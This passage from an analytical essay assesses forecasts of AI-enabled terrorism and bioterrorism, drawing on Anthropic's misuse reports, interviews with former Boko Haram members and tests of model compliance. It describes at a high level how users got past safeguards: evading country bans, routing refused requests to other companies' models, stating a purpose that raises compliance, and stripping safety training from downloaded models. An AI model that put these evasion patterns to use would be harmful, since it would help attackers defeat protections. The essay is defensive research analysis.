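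This forecast of how well the safeguards would work is untested, and it assumes that governments and companies adopt them. TIME noted that at the time the law did not require DNA companies to screen orders, and people can strip the refusals from any model they can download. Tech Against Terrorism's tests of 27 models don't suggest that refusals are reliable either. If participants raised their forecasts by about the same amount for very different dangers, they may have been just as imprecise in lowering them when told about precautions.

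The forecast is still useful for policy because the experts thought most of the added risk was avoidable, and order screening would also work against an attacker who had never used AI.

### Predicting how an attack would happen

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people suppose that something has gone wrong and work out why. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026, applies this to terrorism with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors use current evidence to study how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack. They describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may occur.

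The forecasters start from the observation that AI companies and government institutes now treat an AI-enabled biological attack as a credible concern. That is evidence of how seriously informed people take the danger, but it doesn't give a probability. The forecasters predict how an attack would be carried out, which is easier to prove wrong than a yearly risk of 0.3%. For example, a hypothetical prediction that the attacker would download a model and remove its safeguards would be false if the attacker used a company's ordinary chatbot.

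The nine predictions can be tested only if an attack happens, so thirty years without one would neither support nor refute them, and a sceptic who expects no attack could accept them all. They would also not be fully independent. If several depended on which model the attacker used, that one fact could make all of those right or all of them wrong. The first major attack might well be a cyberattack, and its details would be an unreliable guide to how someone might start an epidemic.

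People would also have to agree on what counts as an AI-enabled attack. Investigators couldn't establish whether Guy Bartkus used a chatbot's advice to build his bomb. If the same evidence were missing after a larger attack, people could argue over whether AI had enabled it, much as Rees and Pinker argued over their bet.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang make predictions about rates instead. Their August 2026 paper, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examines whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a war between great powers will increase the risk of catastrophe as AI improves. For terrorism, they say how likely attempts, success and severity are each to rise, using a scale that British intelligence analysts use. On that scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, "likely" 55% to 75% and "highly likely" 80% to 90%.

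| Source of the added risk | More attempts | More success | More severe attacks | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills that spread from war zones | Unlikely | Likely, and highly likely as AI advances | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Lowest |

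They conclude that more conflict of this kind is likely to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, though the effect could be smaller than they think or, especially for biological attacks, much larger. The ratings for AI help with planning come closest to the question the forecasters answered. Kempkey and colleagues base these ratings on documented plots in which attackers used AI. They think severity is less likely to rise, because most of the physical difficulties remain even with a good plan.

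Kempkey and colleagues' main example of skills spreading from war zones is drones. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels reportedly later joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that only human skill has spread this way so far, not knowledge of AI. The cartels are a good example of how quickly violent groups can take up a new weapon, but they are much weaker evidence about pathogens, because anyone can buy a drone and practise with it until it works.

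The ratings also don't measure the size of any change. Kempkey and colleagues say that "highly likely" describes only their confidence in its direction. A prediction of an increase would be correct whether the annual risk of an attack rose from 0.3% to 0.301% or to 1.5%.

Catastrophic attacks are too rare to test even the predicted direction of change. If their rate doubled from one a century to two, the chance of seeing none in 20 years would fall only from 82% to 67%. Attempts are more common, so they are a better test. If AI systems became common among violent groups and, ten years later, neither the number of serious plots nor the share that succeeded had risen, the ratings for planning would look wrong. However, all the ratings assume that such groups get hold of capable enough AI, and Kempkey and colleagues don't predict when that will happen. A defender of the ratings could always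 say that it hadn't happened yet, and the 2008 commission's warning had a similar escape clause.

### Whether skill at ordinary questions carries over

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that had answers within months or a few years, such as who would win an election. Forecasts are usually scored by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If two people give 60% and 70% to something that doesn't happen, they score 0.36 and 0.49, a difference of 0.13. If they give 0.3% and 1.5% to an epidemic in a given year and it doesn't happen, the difference is about 0.0002. About 600 years would have to pass without an epidemic before their total scores differed by as much as they did on the first question.

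A forecaster with an excellent record can therefore still be wrong by a factor of five, or fifty, about anything this rare. It is also hard to check calibration at this level, because even if 1,000 events were accurately forecast at 0.3% each, only three would happen on average.

AI forecasters have the same problem. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still have to find out how far this success extends to other kinds. One kind he discusses is the conditional forecast, which Williams and colleagues requested when they asked people to imagine that AI had passed a test.

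The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the probability of catastrophes. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that these include biological ones. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. They update their forecasts every week, which should avoid the problem of 2025, when the adjustment for AI was out of date within two months. But the models search the web before they answer and can read the surveys of human experts, so it would be only weak confirmation if they also arrived at 0.3%.

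There is a little evidence that forecasters who are more accurate on near-term questions give lower estimates of the risk. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people who had best predicted the results of the laboratory trial, ten of whom were superforecasters. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, and it fell to 0.10% after they saw the results. The difference between the 15 and the whole group is small compared with the disagreement among the 15, a quarter of whom gave 0.01% or less and another quarter 0.725% or more. How beginners fare in a laboratory is also only one of the things that determine how likely an epidemic is.

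A better test is under way, but it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that the 2022 tournament will allow researchers to compare people's accuracy on questions for 2024 with their accuracy for 2030 and 2050. If the same people do well at all three dates, their views on rarer events will deserve more weight. Until then, it makes sense to trust forecasters most on questions that produce regular results, such as those about laboratory trials and scores on AI tests. There are almost no such results on how many people would try to start an epidemic, so even the best forecasters have rarely been able to check their estimates of that number.

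## What was seen of attackers using AI in 2025 and 2026

Terrorism databases mostly record attacks, so people who give up or fail early seldom appear in them. AI companies can see some of these people, because anyone who asks a company's chatbot for help leaves a trace. In 2026 Anthropic published some of what it found this way. A researcher also published interviews with former members of a terrorist group that had used AI, and Tech Against Terrorism tested how much help AI models would give an attacker.

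### Five biological cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released on 10 September 2026, covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of it was hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda, but five cases involved biological research that could have supported weapons.

| Subject of the research | What the user wanted from Claude | What the safeguards did |
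|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Help with a grant application for work that could make the virus more harmful | Blocked the application, though Claude later helped edit the project's write-ups |
| Bird flu in mammals | Help with planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox | A complete grant application, which took about an hour | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
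| Animal venoms | Help designing possible medicines | Allowed it |
| Toxins | Help with redesigning them and writing progress reports | Allowed it |

The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. All of them had bypassed its ban on users in certain countries.

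Some details were suspicious. The chikungunya work was planned for a military research institute, and the toxin researcher asked Claude to keep some descriptions vague. But the chikungunya research could also have led to a vaccine, and scientists have innocent reasons to be vague about unpublished work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for weapons (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

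Even the scientists in a weapons programme may not always know that they are working on weapons. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case it also told the authorities and other AI companies. The operators of the service the researchers had used to reach Claude were back within days, and they changed the service so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' models. A project can therefore continue after a ban, out of sight of the company that imposed it.

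Some public discussion went further than the evidence. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, told the *Times* that they showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Anthropic had also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. CNN's McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described these as potentially concerning, but Anthropic had called most of them ordinary civilian science.

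The company's six cases involving conventional weapons show intent much more clearly. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Volz writes that the context points to the Houthi militia. A database of attacks would not include a failed test. But the Houthis govern territory and have an arsenal, so they are closer to a state's army than to a lone actor.

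### What former Boko Haram members described

Antonia Juelich's 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria are the most detailed evidence of how a terrorist group uses AI. She published the results in July 2026 as *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, and HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives a full account of the interviews.

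Members of both the group's factions said they had used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, to plan attacks, design explosives and repair weapons. Foreign trainers linked to the Islamic State taught selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and one session drew 30 to 50 people. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools themselves and had to pass questions to commanders or a specialist unit.

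One former fighter recalled that the group had sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60. He said the group had learned with AI's help that 20 men were sometimes enough. Another former fighter thought AI had made the group's bombs more powerful.

These people could know what the group did, but were less able to know what caused the improvement. A group that has just lost 60 men might start sending fewer without anyone's advice. Juelich did not measure how much AI had helped, and does not claim that it enabled any attack that would not otherwise have happened.

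The dates of the accounts are also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, but Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Either way, much of what the former members described must have involved models far weaker than those of late 2026.

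Some of those interviewed were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group had used AI only for conventional ones. Righetti counts someone as having intent only after a month of serious effort, which is much more than telling an interviewer that one would accept such a weapon. The interviews are good evidence that a terrorist group can adopt AI within a couple of years of its becoming widely available, but they provide almost no evidence about how many people would try to start an epidemic.

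### How much help the models gave

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) gives the full results of the test that Bergen cites. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and about a third of the responses contained help useful to an attacker beyond what a web search easily finds. Two models with their safety training deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

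How often the models complied depended heavily on the purpose the user gave. For identical technical content, compliance was 17% with one stated purpose and 42% with another. A model usually cannot check what a user says, so it has even less evidence of intent than Anthropic's investigators had.

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article about the results published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, adds that nine of the 15 models that went beyond public information on CBRN weapons or explosives gave accurate, usable instructions. The article describes instructions only for explosives, so these figures do not show how many models could help with a biological weapon.

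The test probably understates what a persistent attacker could learn, because each request was a single question in English with no second attempt. It may also overstate what a typical user would get, since anyone can download 23 of the 27 models tested, but many people use only the leading companies' chatbots. Nobody in the test had to build anything, and novices in the Active Site trial mostly failed at the laboratory work even with good advice.

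Tech Against Terrorism also lists more than 30 public cases in which AI helped someone with terrorism or other mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The attackers might have killed as many people without AI. Police called the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The Palm Springs bombing followed in May, though investigators never established whether the chatbot's advice mattered.

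In work republished by Small Wars Journal, researchers found that the number of documented plots involving AI rose significantly in 2025. That number would have risen even if AI were no use to attackers, because more people were using AI in general. Suppose 100 people plot attacks each year. If the share of them who use chatbots in daily life grows from a tenth to half, the number of plots involving a chatbot will rise from about 10 to about 50, with no change in the total number of plots or their chance of success.

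### Whether the records can give a base rate

The five biological cases can't simply be added to a count of attempts, because Anthropic cannot tell whether the chance that each was weapons work is closer to 1% or 50%. At 1%, the five together would add 0.05 of an attempt to the record, and at 50% they would add 2.5. At least four of the five also had links to state institutions or programmes, so any weapons work in those cases would belong to the history of government programmes, which is the wrong reference class for a lone actor.

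Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and warns that they are not typical, so their number does not show how common such research is. The search that found 35 research efforts does not show this either, because it looked for activity associated with particular states' institutions and would have missed someone working alone.

A company would still need to know what share of attempts it catches, and what share of would-be attackers use its models, to estimate the total from a count of confirmed attempts. Suppose it confirms three in a year. If it catches half of the attempts that involve its models, and a fifth of would-be attackers use those models, there were about 30 attempts in all. If it catches 90% and half of would-be attackers use its models, there were about seven. The company could estimate its detection rate by having testers pose as attackers, but it would struggle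 to find out how many real attackers had not used its models.

The count can also change when attackers' behaviour doesn't. Anthropic's page *Threat Intelligence* explains that its investigators find cases through detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. If any of these improved, the company would find more cases. One account can also represent many people, as it probably did when Boko Haram's specialist units asked a chatbot questions on behalf of groups of fighters.

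The attackers who are easiest to catch are probably the least dangerous. Anthropic regards it as a sign of unsophistication when a user openly says they want to do harm, since a more careful user would present the work as ordinary science. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no record with any company.

Even so, a company's records can show things that databases of attacks cannot, such as how long a user keeps working on a project and where it goes wrong. Anthropic saw both with the rocket test in Yemen. The records may also include attempts that never become public, which could help settle disagreements like the one over how many ricin plots go unreported. If several companies published a yearly count of users who clearly wanted to cause an epidemic and worked towards it for at least a month, along with an estimate of how many they missed, forecasters would have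 much better evidence for the number they find hardest to estimate.

AI companies sometimes notice a possible attacker in advance. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooter who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan an attack, and reports that OpenAI did not contact local police although its safety team had recommended doing so. To learn anything about base rates from such a case, a forecaster would also need to know how many other users had caused similar concern and never hurt anyone.

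### The case for attending to ordinary attacks

Almost all the clear examples of attackers using AI involve guns, bombs, rockets or drones. Ryan Brobst, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that AI companies have concentrated on the worst attacks and neglected the most likely ones. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with conventional weapons, and many of their attacks fail because of technical incompetence or poor logistics. Brobst wants companies to treat conventional threats as about as important as CBRN weapons, and to consider each threat's probability as well as its potential harm.

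He illustrates what better information could do by comparing similar attacks. The shooting in San Bernardino, California, in 2015 killed 14 people, while the Islamic State's attacks in Paris the same year killed 130. He attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. But the San Bernardino attackers were a married couple, while a large team backed by an organisation carried out the Paris attacks. A chatbot could have helped the couple plan, but it could not have provided more attackers.

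Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI to have a smaller effect in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. They say terrorists adopt technology capably but are rarely the first to use it. A group that experiments with a new weapon risks wasting scarce money and exposing its members, while familiar methods work well enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Byman and Subrahmanian think AI will make low-level attackers modestly more competent but can't give them experience, trustworthy accomplices or the ability to stay calm.

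Adopters can still move quickly. Brian Fishman, who studied al-Qaeda at West Point, recalls in Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, that in 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why the group was making so little use of social media. Three years later it was doing so in earnest. Fishman expects terrorists to take up simple autonomous weapons sooner than armies would like, because they don't mind much if a weapon hits the wrong person. (He co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, and acknowledges that this gives him a commercial interest.)

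Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorists as conservative, tending to adopt proven methods rather than pioneer new ones. This is more reassuring about biological weapons than about drones. Armies have shown what a cheap drone can do, but no terrorist has yet shown that a small group can start an epidemic. If one did, this conservatism would offer much less protection, because later groups would be copying a method that had worked.

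The recent cases also can't show what attackers would do with better help from AI. Boko Haram's members learned to use AI when models were much worse at biology, and some of those models refused dangerous requests. The group may have chosen conventional weapons because it wanted them, or only because they were practical at the time.

### Why companies act on capability

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use CBRN weapons. Its announcement called this "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

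Both decisions depended on what the models might be able to do, and neither required estimating how many people would try to misuse them. This is partly for convenience, because a company can test a model's knowledge of biology before releasing it but cannot know the intentions of everyone who might use it. It can also be sound reasoning if the safeguards impose little burden.

Suppose a set of safeguards costs $100 million a year, including the inconvenience to honest users, and prevents half of the epidemics that AI would otherwise enable. Righetti uses figures of about $8 million per life and an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. The safeguards are then worth their cost if, without them, AI would raise the annual chance of an epidemic by more than about 1 in 100,000. In his central estimate, AI raises that chance from 0.15% to 1.0%, an increase about 850 times the threshold. The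 safeguards would therefore still be worth their cost if he had overestimated intent a hundredfold.

If the safeguards cost $10 billion a year, the added risk would have to be about 1 in 1,000 to justify them. They would still be worthwhile on Righetti's central estimate, but not quite if intent were a tenth as high. A company can therefore ignore the number of would-be attackers when deciding on a cheap filter, but not when deciding whether to withhold a whole model or a large part of biology.

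Safeguards are likely to obstruct more legitimate research as models improve. Anthropic now restricts a wide range of biological questions on some of its newest models because it can no longer be confident that these models would not help a skilled scientist do dangerous research. But its safeguards allowed the venom and toxin projects, and blocking all work of that kind would also obstruct the search for new painkillers. The company thinks the only safe solution is to limit its models' most advanced biological abilities to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

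The benefit of safeguards is uncertain too. Anthropic acted voluntarily, and *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) points out that there are no legal safeguards against such misuse. If people refused by one company can turn to another, as the chikungunya researchers' service did, the first company's safeguards will prevent fewer attacks than the calculation assumes. Jason Kaelber, who uses AI to engineer biological molecules, doubts that stronger safeguards on AI models would do much to prevent biological threats. His *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) explains that the most important design tools are not chatbots, and recommends preparing for pandemics of viruses that scientists already know. His objection applies less to novices, who would need a chatbot's explanations more than a specialist's design program.

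### Where the two positions conflict

Brobst mainly asks which AI-enabled attacks are most likely, while the companies ask which could do so much harm that they should take precautions before knowing how likely those attacks are. Byman and Subrahmanian accept both answers. They expect mostly small changes in terrorism, but they also want AI companies to have some obligation to guard against dangerous biological and chemical agents.

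The positions do conflict over money and attention. *Guardrails Under Test* objects that speculative catastrophes get the funding while AI is already helping violent people. Whether that priority is a mistake depends on how many deaths each threat is expected to cause. If conventional terrorism kills 8,000 people a year and AI makes it 10% deadlier, that adds 800 deaths a year. On Righetti's published figures, an AI system that passed his tests and had no added safeguards would cause about 12,000 more deaths a year from epidemics, so biological threats should come first. If intent were a tenth of what he assumes, the figure would be 1,200, and biological threats would be only slightly ahead. At the rate in his appendix, one attempt per billion people, it would be just under 600, and conventional attacks should come first.

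A company should also compare how many of those deaths it could prevent. Bomb-making instructions are already easy to find, so a chatbot that refuses to give them may stop few attacks. Refusing to help with a virus could prevent more if expert advice is harder to get elsewhere, but would achieve little if the obstacle is laboratory skill.

Some precautions work against both kinds of attack. A team that can recognise banned users who return under new names is as useful against bomb-makers as against someone working on a pathogen. But filters for biological questions and specialists in explosives have to be paid for separately, and a company that wants to divide its budget between them by expected deaths has to estimate how many people would try each kind of attack.
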